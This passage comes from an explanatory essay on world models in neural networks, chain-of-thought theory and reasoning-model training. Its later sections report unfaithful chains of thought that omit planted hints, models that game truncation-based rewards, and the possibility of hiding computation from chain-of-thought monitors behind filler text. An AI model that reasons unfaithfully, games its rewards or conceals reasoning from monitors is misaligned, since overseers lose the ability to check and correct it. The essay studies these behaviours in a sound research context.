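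Li and colleagues also altered the network's activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. In 1,000 test cases, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both missing and extra moves. The network's original predictions, scored against the same altered boards, would have averaged 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game can reach, so the network can't have memorised its legal moves. The average there was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for the original predictions.

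### A state representation or a world model?

The probes decode the current board, so they directly show a state representation. Together with the interventions, they are strong evidence that the network computes the position and uses it to predict legal moves.

There is also some evidence that Othello-GPT has a world model. The network has to produce a new board after every move, and *Emergent Linear Representations* found that it encodes which discs the move has turned over. An observer could add any legal move to the list of moves, run the network and use the probe to read the resulting board. Together, the network and probe would take a state and an action and give the next state, so by this standard Othello-GPT has an implicit world model.

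*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a mapping of a world that ideally preserves the world's structure (a homomorphism). For Othello, if a move turns board A into board B, it should also turn the encoding of A into the encoding of B. This is stricter than requiring each board to be readable from its own encoding, because the changes between boards must also match.

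None of this shows that the network explicitly predicts the board each candidate move would lead to and chooses between them. It does have to determine whether each move would turn over at least one disc, since only those moves are legal, but it can do that without computing the whole next board. Comparing outcomes also wouldn't help the version trained on random games, because its training doesn't reward winning.

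### Looking ahead within the network

A network that outputs one token at a time could still look ahead. Anthropic reported in 2025 that one of its language models selects a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. If the first line of a couplet ends in "light", such a model could pick "night" and then choose words that lead up to it. This counts against the idea that a language model only works out the next word. It also weakens the argument that errors must accumulate from token to token, because the later tokens have a common target.

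But a poem is an unusually easy case for looking ahead. The model writes the whole line itself, so it can make sure the line ends in "night" without predicting how anything else will respond. An agent that writes a command can't ensure the result in the same way, because the result also depends on the machine.

### A map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that gives good directions has learned a map. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a street graph with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as a line of text with the origin, the destination and a series of compass directions. They trained one network on shortest routes, one on shortest routes under simulated traffic, and one on random walks.

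Between 96% and 99% of the routes the networks produced for new pairs of places were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest one 97% of the time. A linear probe could identify the current intersection from each network's activations with at least 91% accuracy.

The researchers then used two measures that depend only on what a network outputs. Let L(s) be the set of continuations that the network allows after the partial route s, where "allows" means giving each turn a probability above 1%. **Compression** tests two partial routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination. What is possible from there doesn't depend on how the taxi arrived, so the network should satisfy

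L(s₁) = L(s₂)

**Distinction** tests whether the network tells apart partial routes that lead to different situations. Some continuations are possible after one route but not the other, and the score (recall) is the share of these that the network also accepts after only that route.

| Training routes | Intersection read by probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
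| Shortest with simulated traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The probe can succeed while compression fails, because the network may encode the current intersection even though its output depends on the route taken to get there.

The compression test is strict, however. The researchers sampled 30 whole continuations for each pair of partial routes, and the pair failed if any one of them mismatched. When they compared only the next turn, the random-walk network scored 100%. Its score of 0.50 on whole continuations could therefore come from quite rare errors.

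To test whether the errors were just occasional slips, the researchers drew the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes. Wherever a route took an impossible turn, their program added a street to make it possible. Some streets on the resulting map ran in directions that contradicted their labels, and others would have needed flyovers. The researchers then drew a second map from correct routes with random mistakes added at the same rate as the network's, and it looked much more like Manhattan. This suggests that the network's mistakes were not just random departures from a correct map.

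The researchers tested the practical effect by forcing detours. They sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, while keeping the destination reachable. For the network trained on shortest routes, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66% with detours at 1% of turns, and to 6% with detours at 10% of turns. The network trained on random walks was much more robust, and 97% of its routes were valid even when the researchers replaced half of its turns with random legal ones.

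The training data for a network trained only on shortest routes has no examples of a taxi leaving one, so it isn't surprising that the network makes mistakes after a wrong turn. This matters for agents because much of their training text shows competent people acting sensibly. Such text may contain little about what happens after a strange command, although online questions about software errors contain many examples.

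### Othello again, and a seating puzzle

Vafa and colleagues also applied their measures to the two versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction, and almost always produced legal games when the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27, and only 5% of its games were legal when one move in ten was replaced at random. These results support Li and colleagues' conclusion for the version trained on random games but not for the other, even though a probe could read more than 90% of the squares in both. Random behaviour covers more of the world than expert behaviour, and Klindt and colleagues recommend it for training a JEPA for a similar reason.

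These networks learned a single task from scratch. To test general language models, the researchers used puzzles about three people in three seats, with clues such as "person B is two seats away from person C". When the clues determined where everyone sat, GPT-4 solved every puzzle. To measure compression, the researchers gave a model two different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, and asked whether further statements could be true. The models could reason in text before answering. GPT-4 gave consistent answers in only 21% of cases. The best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, did so in 53%.

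GPT-4 may still have been able to keep track of the arrangements. A case counted as a failure if the model contradicted itself on any of five further statements. If each answer had an independent 84% chance of being right, two answers would agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), and all five pairs would agree about 21% of the time. Ordinary reasoning mistakes could therefore explain the score. The models are also more than two years old and much less capable than today's, so their scores are weak evidence about current reasoning models.

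### Orbits without gravity

A world model should help with more than the task on which a network learned it. Someone who understands gravity can predict where a planet will be and also calculate the force on it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* to design a test they call an inductive bias probe. They take a trained network, train it a little more on a new task whose answers depend only on the true state, then look at how it generalises to unseen cases. If the network has learned the state, it should treat two inputs alike when they lead to the same state.

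They trained a network with 109 million parameters on the planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the next positions explained more than 99.99% of the variation. They then gave it further training to output the force on each planet, which Newton's law determines from the two masses and the distance between planet and sun:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest badly. The researchers then trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One took the cosine of a cosine and depended only on a mass. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's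 law every time.

The same researchers repeated the test with Othello. They randomly labelled every board 0 or 1, trained the networks on a few labelled games, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to different games that ended in the same board. A transformer (the type of network used in most language models) that had already learned from 20 million games scored 0.70 out of a perfect 1, and one that started from random parameters scored 0.71. Learning to predict moves had not made the network more likely to use the board when learning a new task. The full test also measures whether networks distinguish between different boards, and networks that scored better on it tended to be better at learning natural tasks, such as judging which player has more discs.

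This need not contradict the earlier results, because the two kinds of test measure different things. Li and colleagues showed that the network's activations represent the board and that this representation affects the predicted moves. The later test shows that a network may not rely on the board when it learns another task. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks instead group together boards that have the same legal moves. When they trained a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the correct one, so it had kept the information its original task needed.

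### Ellipses instead of forces

The planet network may have learned a good model of orbits other than Newton's. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and anyone who knows the ellipse can predict where the planet will go next. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that similar networks can learn either Kepler's description or Newton's, depending on how much of the past they receive as input.

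Liu and colleagues first gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens. The 2025 network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, so at the start of training it had no information that token 3,500 is next to token 3,501. Even after training, a linear probe of its tokens recovered only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. Switching to numbers made small errors build up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away, but adding random noise to the past positions during training largely prevented this. The networks learned to continue from slightly wrong inputs, which is one way to limit the accumulation of errors that LeCun worries about.

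When a network could see the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, explaining 99.8% of the variation, but only about 90% of the variation in the force. With just the last two positions, the results were reversed, and the probes explained 99.9% of the variation in the force and about 90% for the ellipse. Newton's mechanics shows why two positions are enough. If r is the planet's position, a its acceleration and Δt a short time between observations, then

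r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of gravity. Training a network on only two positions therefore strongly favors calculating the acceleration, whereas a network given 100 positions can fit a curve instead.

This changes the interpretation of the 2025 result, because a transformer can represent Newton's force, and one that doesn't may have learned a different regularity that is better for its task. The networks with longer histories made more accurate predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. But Liu and colleagues used a simpler simulation, with a single planet orbiting the sun. They also relied on linear probes, so their results don't show that the networks use the force they encode.

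The difference between the two descriptions matters when something acts on the planet. If a rocket pushes it, a model based on forces can add the push to gravity and predict the new path immediately. A model based on ellipses needs several positions on the new orbit before it can fit a curve to them, much as the agent with the successor representation had to walk through the swapped doors again. The planets in the training data were never pushed, so predicting their orbits didn't require the network to learn how a push changes them. A language model's training text does include many actions and their results, so the failure to learn gravity from undisturbed orbits is weak evidence that language models can't learn the effects of actions.

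## What chain of thought adds, and whether it decides the answer

Most of the networks in these studies produced each move, turn or position without writing anything first. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers. Writing them gives the model more computation and can let it work out what an action would lead to. But the model's activations may already determine the answer before the text begins, and the model may then write reasoning to fit it.

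### A fixed number of steps per token

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers that the layer below computed for the current token and earlier ones, then passes the result up. After the last layer, the network outputs probabilities for the next token. A network with 100 layers goes through all 100 once for each token it produces, whether the question is 2 + 2 or a page of equations. Each layer can do a huge number of calculations in parallel, but a lower layer can't use a result that only a higher layer has computed.

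Writing gets around this limit because each new token goes back in at the bottom of the stack. Suppose there are five cups in a row and a list of moves that rearrange them. A network that writes down the order of the cups after every move only needs enough layers to work out one move at a time. With 1,000 moves, a chain of dependent calculations can run through the stack 1,000 times. But each token carries little information, at most 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens.

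A network that has to answer immediately must combine all the moves within its layers. It could use fewer layers than moves by merging neighbouring moves in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 moves. But each doubling of the list adds a round, so a network with a fixed number of layers should fail on a long enough list, unless some other method avoids the extra rounds. Most complexity theorists (researchers who study how much computation problems require) believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

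### What the theorems establish

The theorems compare transformers with standard classes of problems. **TC⁰** contains the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of components that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. In **NC¹**, the components are simpler, but the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the length, as in merging moves in pairs. **P** contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the length. Finding the shortest route through a street network is one example.

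*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) relates these classes to the number of tokens a transformer writes before answering a question of length n.

| Tokens written first | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory |
| In proportion to n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can work out in one reading, including the cups |
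| Up to any power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

For a question of 1,000 tokens, log n is only about ten tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no specific problem where so few would help. To prove that longer texts help, they construct a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, and writes one token for each of the machine's steps. They also prove that a transformer that writes t tokens can do no more than a Turing machine can in roughly t² + n² steps.

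The claim that a transformer can't track the cups without writing out steps depends on the unproved conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. The transformers in the proofs are also slightly idealised. Their numbers can have more digits for longer texts, and the construction for written steps uses a simplified form of attention (the operation that reads from earlier tokens) and a modified normalisation step.

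Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, assume that the transformer computes with a fixed number of digits, which is closer to real hardware. Such a transformer is even weaker when it answers directly, and can't reliably determine whether most bits in a long enough string are ones. But if it writes T tokens before answering, it can compute anything that a circuit with T logic gates can.

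*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same kind of reasoning to arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, using whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. If the conjecture is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer all such problems directly unless its size grows faster than any power of the problem's length. But a transformer of fixed size, with five layers for arithmetic and four for equations, can write out the whole solution line by line, because each line is easy to work out from the previous one.

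Feng and colleagues extend the result to dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by solving smaller ones first and storing the results. Some planning problems can be solved this way. For example, a program can find the best five-move route through a building by finding the best one-move routes, using them to find the best two-move routes, and so on. So in principle, a language model could do a planner's calculation in text if it had accurate information about what each move does.

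### Possible in principle, and learned in practice

These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal design the parameters for their positive results themselves, as do Feng and colleagues.

Training experiments agree with the theory on small problems. When Feng and colleagues trained transformers to give answers directly, accuracy was mostly below 60%. Transformers trained on worked solutions learned to solve the problems and also handled inputs longer than those in their training. In the 2024 experiments by Li and colleagues, networks that composed rearrangements without writing out the steps needed many layers or failed altogether, while networks that wrote the steps needed only a few. But these networks had many correct steps to imitate. People can't supply such steps for problems they don't know how to solve, so the experiments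 don't show that a model will discover the right steps by itself. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) is part of newer work that tries to prove what models learn through training.

The theorems also don't predict the length at which a particular network will fail, and current models can do a lot before they write anything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute had models answer competition mathematics problems with no chain of thought. GPT-6 Astra had a 50% time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high because some of the problems may have been in its training data.

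A designer can also increase the number of steps per token by running the same layers more than once. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), The Information reported that Astra does this. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as writing that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The same essay argues that running 32 layers twice should make a model no harder to monitor than running 64 layers once. In both cases the number of steps is larger but still fixed, and long calculations still have to go through the text.

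### Solving a block puzzle in text

A chain of thought can contain predictions, though the extra computation it provides is not itself prediction. In a classic puzzle, block C sits on block A, and block B stands on the table next to them. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The solver may move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. A model might write the following.

| Line | Text | Role |
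|---|---|---|
| 1 | C is on A. A and B are on the table. | State |
| 2 | The tower needs B on C, so try moving B onto C. | Candidate action |
| 3 | Now B is on C, C is on A, and A is on the table. | Prediction |
| 4 | A has to go on top of B, but it is buried under both blocks. This is no good. | Evaluation |
| 5 | Go back. C is on A, and A and B are on the table. | State |
| 6 | Try moving C to the table. | Candidate action |
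| 7 | Now all three blocks are on the table with nothing on top of them. | Prediction |
| 8 | B can go on C, and then A can go on B. | Candidate actions |
| 9 | That leaves A on B and B on C, which is the goal. | Prediction and evaluation |

If line 4 is why the model gives up its first idea, the model is predicting explicitly, although it has no separate module for prediction. The text contains most of what LeCun's planner would compute when searching for actions. Line 3, for example, is the output of a world model.

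Line 5 shows an advantage of trying the move in text first. Moving B onto C and back again would waste two moves with real blocks, but in text the model only has to write the old state again. If an action can't be undone, trying it in text first could prevent the damage altogether.

The model also has to copy whatever the move doesn't change. "Move B onto C" doesn't mention A, but the model has to record in line 3 that A is still underneath. In Feng and colleagues' arithmetic proof, each line of a written solution also evaluates one operation and copies the rest.

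### Where the likeness to a simulator ends

Many chains of thought don't predict the outcome of any action. When a model solves 3x + 5 = 20 by writing 3x = 15 and then x = 5, it isn't forecasting how anything outside the text will respond, although "subtract 5 from both sides" could be called an action and the new equation its predicted result. A model that writes "the largest city is Sydney, but the capital is Canberra" is even further from planning, because it is recalling facts and hasn't considered any action.

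Nothing outside the model checks the predicted states, either. Suppose line 3 wrongly placed B on C and listed A as clear. The model could then move A onto B and report success, and each later line would follow correctly from the mistake. A chess program can't make this error, because code computes its next position from the rules. In a chain of thought, the same network proposes the move, predicts the result and evaluates it, so an error about the blocks can affect all three steps. An agent working in a terminal can check its prediction against a command's output, but only after running the command.

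The model may not actually be searching, either. AI textbooks have used this puzzle for decades, so the model may reproduce a memorized solution and add a false start because worked examples often include one. The table would then contain the same lines as if the model had searched.

### Is language a good medium for predictions?

Another objection is that words represent shapes and movement poorly. A short sentence can describe any of the 13 possible arrangements of three blocks, but whether a tall tower will fall depends on exact positions, weights and friction. A person imagining the fall doesn't seem to describe it in sentences first.

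Suppose the robot that chose between 48 pushes tracks 1,000 points on a box and predicts their positions at 20 moments of each push. With three coordinates per point, a single choice involves 2.88 million numbers, and a language model would need at least one token for most of them to write them out. It could instead write "the box slides left and turns a little", but this may omit the fact that matters, such as whether a corner ends up over the table's edge. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* similarly distinguishes language models, which are good at compressing people's linguistic knowledge, from world models, which should compress sensory observations and actions.

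However, a model can also write an equation, or write a short program that simulates the box and have a computer run it. The objection is also much weaker for an agent that works in a terminal. File names, permissions and the contents of a configuration file are already text, so the agent loses little by describing them in words.

### Does the answer depend on the text?

A text that looks like planning may not have influenced the answer. Researchers test whether the answer depends on what the text contains. They separately test the text's **faithfulness**, the degree to which it reports the factors that determined the answer. A text can influence the answer and still be unfaithful. For example, a manager who wants to hire a friend may write a list of the friend's merits that leaves out the friendship, and then be persuaded by the list.

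The philosophical paper *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a chain of thought can serve as a record of thinking only for systems that use it to reason. Any chain of thought that another system generates "will play no role in the system".

### Cutting the text short

The simplest way to test whether a chain of thought decides the answer is to remove part of the chain and make the model answer anyway. If the answer stays the same, the missing part was probably unnecessary. Lanham and colleagues tried this in 2023. According to *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), the answer often didn't change, especially with larger models.

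Reasoning models give similar results. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) kept the first 75%, 50% or 25% of each chain of thought and added a sentence telling the model that it had enough information to answer. With 75% of the text, the models lost almost no accuracy. With 25%, nearly half of the originally correct solutions stayed correct. Some wrong answers became right, so the later text had sometimes led the model to a wrong answer.

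Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied when a model's answer becomes fixed. After each reasoning step, they measured how likely the model would be to give each answer if it had to answer immediately. The model typically made several temporary guesses, then settled on a stable answer with high confidence, often within a single step. This usually happened well before the chain of thought ended, and the remaining steps left the probability unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened the chain of thought by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

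This finding is easy to overstate. The steps before the change seemed to matter, because the model had no stable answer without them. A later step that changes nothing may still be useful as a check. Adding up a restaurant bill a second time usually gives the same total, but it would catch a mistake in the first count. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested eight open-weight models on seven benchmarks and found that late steps were padding in tasks where the model settled on an answer early, but that cutting them in other tasks removed real computation.

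Another technical problem with truncation is that the model may keep reasoning after the cut. A reasoning model normally writes a marker to end its reasoning and then gives the answer. *Analysis of Spurious CoT Termination* (2026) inserted this marker early in the reasoning of four models. The models often kept reasoning in the part meant for the answer, with corrections such as "Wait", until they wrote the marker again. They did this more often when the researchers removed more of the reasoning. If the model wrote some of the missing reasoning again after the cut, a correct answer doesn't show that this reasoning was unnecessary.

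A changed answer can also be misleading, because cutting the second half of a calculation removes numbers that any reader would do worse without. *CRoS* (2026) used truncation tests as training rewards, so models were rewarded when removing text changed their answers. The models learned to score well on the tests without reasoning better. Their chains of thought averaged 350 or 316 tokens, depending on the test, compared with 1,890 when the reward depended only on the answer. The share of informative steps also fell, from 52% to 41% and 31%.

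### Inserting errors

Researchers can also change the text instead of removing it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They changed one step, for instance by replacing a 2 with a 7, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google.

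| Questions | Accuracy before any change | Inserted errors that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The model depended more on its text when the questions were harder for it. But the researchers had changed numbers in the school mathematics problems and inserted false statements in the other questions, so the kind of error could also have contributed to the difference. They therefore tested both kinds again. False statements misled the model in only 6.5% of the school problems, while wrong numbers misled it in 64.5% of a set of hard arithmetic problems. The difficulty of the question mattered much more than the kind of error.

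Jia and Mu conclude that when the model recovers, the written text did not determine the answer. This is too strong, because the model continues writing after the error and can copy the correct 2 from the question, then finish the calculation in new text. Its recovery shows that it didn't need that one line, but doesn't show that it could have answered without writing. They also tested a small model trained on a reasoning model's output, and it gave wrong answers less often after an inserted error. An ability to repair mistakes makes the test harder to interpret. All three of their models had fewer than ten billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to the largest current models.

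The same method would work on the block puzzle. A researcher could change line 3 to list A as clear, then let the model continue. If the model moves A onto B and reports that the puzzle is solved, it is relying on the written state. If it writes that A is still at the bottom, it has worked out the state again or remembered it, and the original line wasn't essential.

### Replacing the text with dots

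Some of the benefit of chain of thought might come from having more tokens to process, regardless of their content. Researchers test this by replacing the chain of thought with filler of the same length, such as a row of dots. If the model does as well with the dots, the content of the chain of thought didn't matter.

The theorems give a reason to expect dots to help less than words. The researcher chooses the dots in advance, so they lengthen the input but can't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer. Even if the number of dots grows as a power of the question's length, a transformer that answers right after them can solve only problems in TC⁰. The extra positions let it do more calculations in parallel, which may help with some problems.

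In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that filler did not make their model more accurate than answering directly, but that model is now very old. The argument from the theorems may also fail for some designs that reuse layers. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes models in which the early passes for one token can read results from the late passes for previous tokens. Such a model could do a long calculation in its activations while writing "arbitrary filler".

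### Planting hints

A fourth kind of test measures faithfulness directly. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it. The researcher then checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. If the model switches on 100 questions and mentions the hint in 20 of those chains of thought, the measured faithfulness is 20%.

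In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models justified biased answers without mentioning what had biased them. According to Jia and Mu, the reasoning models that Chen and colleagues tested in 2025 acknowledged using hints less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026), which covers several families of reasoning models, reports much higher rates, but they depended on how the texts were scored. A language model judged 69.7% of them faithful, while a second method, based partly on matching phrases, gave 82.6%. The two methods disagreed most about hints that appealed to the user's opinion. The models also sometimes mentioned a hint in their reasoning but not in their answer, so the answer alone would give a less complete account.

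A model that doesn't mention the hint may still have used its written reasoning to reach the answer. The hint could have led it to write an argument for C, and that argument could then have led it to choose C. So a low score on this test means that readers can't rely on the reasoning to list everything that influenced the model, not that the reasoning had no effect on the answer.

### GPT-6 Astra

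OpenAI uses chains of thought to watch for misbehaviour, so it measures their **monitorability**, which is how well an observer can infer facts about a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. The observer is usually another model. In one kind of test, it reads Astra's chain of thought and judges whether a planted hint changed the answer. In another, it tries to work out which steps Astra took to solve a problem. OpenAI stated in *Safety overview* on 3 September 2026 that Astra's monitorability was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

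The system card attributes most of the decrease to shorter texts. Astra more often wrote little or nothing before it answered, and what it did write often left out the evidence that the observer needed. The gap mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared longer texts, but not in every test. In one set of health questions, the patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion. Its final answers, however, acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did.

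Astra can also write text unrelated to the question it is answering. OpenAI asked it which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about something else. Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk, then gave the right answer. The text wasn't needed for a question it could answer from memory.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can conceal its reasoning in unrelated sentences when a problem requires a chain of thought. When a task needed written reasoning, that reasoning was visible in the text. This loosely agrees with the theorems, since a long calculation has to pass its intermediate results through something. But Astra can solve harder problems without written reasoning than Sol could, so fewer tasks now require visible reasoning.

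### What a written prediction is evidence of

Suppose a terminal agent writes "this will remove only the temporary files" and then runs a deletion command. A researcher could use Scalena and colleagues' method to measure the probability of the command before and after that sentence. If the probability is 98% both times, the sentence didn't change the decision. It could still have been a working safety check. To test that, the researcher would have to replace the sentence with a prediction of harm and see whether the agent stops. If it does, the agent is using its written predictions, even if they normally confirm what it was going to do anyway.

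Written predictions are better evidence of how a model plans when the model fails without them. If an agent can solve a 20-step puzzle only by writing down each state, and changing one of those states changes its later moves, then the text is almost certainly part of how it plans. A correct prediction before an easy action is much weaker evidence, because the model may have chosen the action in a single pass through its layers. A model that writes no prediction may still have made one, as the Sokoban agent suggests.

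A capable model can choose a destructive action without writing any reasoning. Deleting a database, for example, takes only one short command. A reassuring prediction written before such a command may therefore not have influenced it, and even if it did, the prediction may be wrong.

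## How o1-style models are trained and where their abilities come from

If a reasoning model predicts outcomes in its text and acts on those predictions, it learned to do so in training, since nobody programmed it to. The training method therefore gives some indication of which habits to expect. It also matters for a related dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably.

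### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the company used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason in a chain of thought. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, rose smoothly as OpenAI used more computing for this training, and also as the model used more on each question. OpenAI graphed both results with computing on a logarithmic scale, so equal steps along the axis multiply the amount of computing by the same factor.

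| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one answer per problem | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 13.4% | 83.3% |
| Codeforces programming contests, percentile among human competitors | 11th | 89th |
| GPQA Diamond science questions, one answer | 50.6% | 77.3% |

The gains were largest where answers are easy to check. In blind comparisons, people preferred the early version, o1-preview, to GPT-4o by a large margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some tasks involving ordinary language.

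OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, the training problems, the learning algorithm or how it scored the answers. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users and showed them a summary written by a model. Its reasons included competitive advantage and monitoring. OpenAI wanted to check the reasoning for signs of manipulation, for example, and thought this would work only if it didn't train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable.

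### Four guesses about the method

Researchers outside OpenAI tried to work out the rest. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, a newsletter essay from late 2024, discusses four possible explanations from a lecture by the computer scientist Sasha Rush.

The simplest possible method for training o1 is guess and check. The model writes many chains of thought, a program keeps those that end in a correct answer, and training makes the model more likely to write such chains. Another candidate is process rewards, where a second model scores each step of the reasoning and not just the answer. OpenAI might also have used explicit search like AlphaZero's, with partial solutions in place of board positions. Or it might have taught the model to correct itself, using texts in which a wrong attempt is followed by a better one.

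Interconnects first guessed that o1 was trained with process rewards and used a limited search when answering. It later favoured the explanation that o1 is a single model that writes a single chain of thought and was trained mainly on whether its final answers are right. Explicit search would have put o1 much closer to LeCun's design, because separate code would have compared possible continuations before choosing one.

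One reason was that OpenAI could have produced its graph of test-time compute without search. Anyone can draw a similar graph by sampling many answers to each question, sorting them by length and plotting the accuracy for each length. Search would also explain how OpenAI controlled the amount of computing, since an operator can tell a search program to try more branches. But it is hard to divide a messy text into steps that a program could branch from and evaluate reliably, and each example of o1's reasoning that OpenAI published reads as one continuous text. The developers of another model, Tülu 3, had also seen it write things like "wait, let me check that" after unusually long training that judged only its final answers.

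None of this rules out search during training. A developer could use search to find a good solution, turn it into one text with a false start and a correction, and train the model on that text. Interconnects also suggests that OpenAI probably used other language models to identify where some chains went wrong. The single-chain hypothesis became more convincing when other developers published reasoning models that did not use search.

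### The recipe DeepSeek published

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the method behind its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has since become the usual choice for training on problems whose answers a program can check, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

The model answers each problem several times. Answer i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if its final result is correct and 0 if it isn't, and the training program compares it with the rest of its group:

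Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here Aᵢ is the **advantage**, r̄ is the group's average reward, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose 2 of 8 answers are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

The advantage sets how strongly the program raises or lowers the probability of every token in the answer. The program also limits how much changing a token's probability in one update can improve the training objective, so that a lucky answer doesn't change the model too much.

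| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A rare success has a large effect on training, but a group of attempts with no successes has no effect. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns nothing from the problems furthest beyond its ability, even though it most needs to learn from these.

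An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well an unfinished answer is likely to turn out. GRPO replaces this network with the group's average score. In LeCun's terms, training with GRPO involves neither a world model nor a critic.

### Habits that pay

No step of this procedure requires the model to predict the consequences of an action. Training makes a sentence like "suppose I move this block, then that one is stuck" more probable only because it appears in answers that are right. A false start in a correct answer gets the same +1.73 as the step that solved the problem. Over many groups, padding should appear about as often in wrong answers as in right ones, so its gains and losses roughly cancel, whereas a useful check should appear more often in right ones.

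DeepSeek-R1 developed habits that its reward did not specify. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* mentions its "aha moment", when the model began to reconsider its own reasoning. Its training was model-free under the definitions used earlier, but the resulting policy may still make predictions, as the Sokoban agent seems to.

Whether predicting consequences helps a model during training depends on the tasks. Predicting how a machine will respond can't help with a mathematics problem, but it should help a coding agent, whose reward depends on what its commands do. If the agent trains on a disposable copy of a machine, however, it may do just as well by trying a command and looking at the result, since it loses at most the reward for one attempt if it destroys the copy. Such training could produce a very capable agent without teaching it to be especially careful with commands it can't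 undo.

### Giving the base model more attempts

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model writes. This led researchers to ask how much of a reasoning model's ability is already in the base model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two models by letting both try each problem many times. It measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct.

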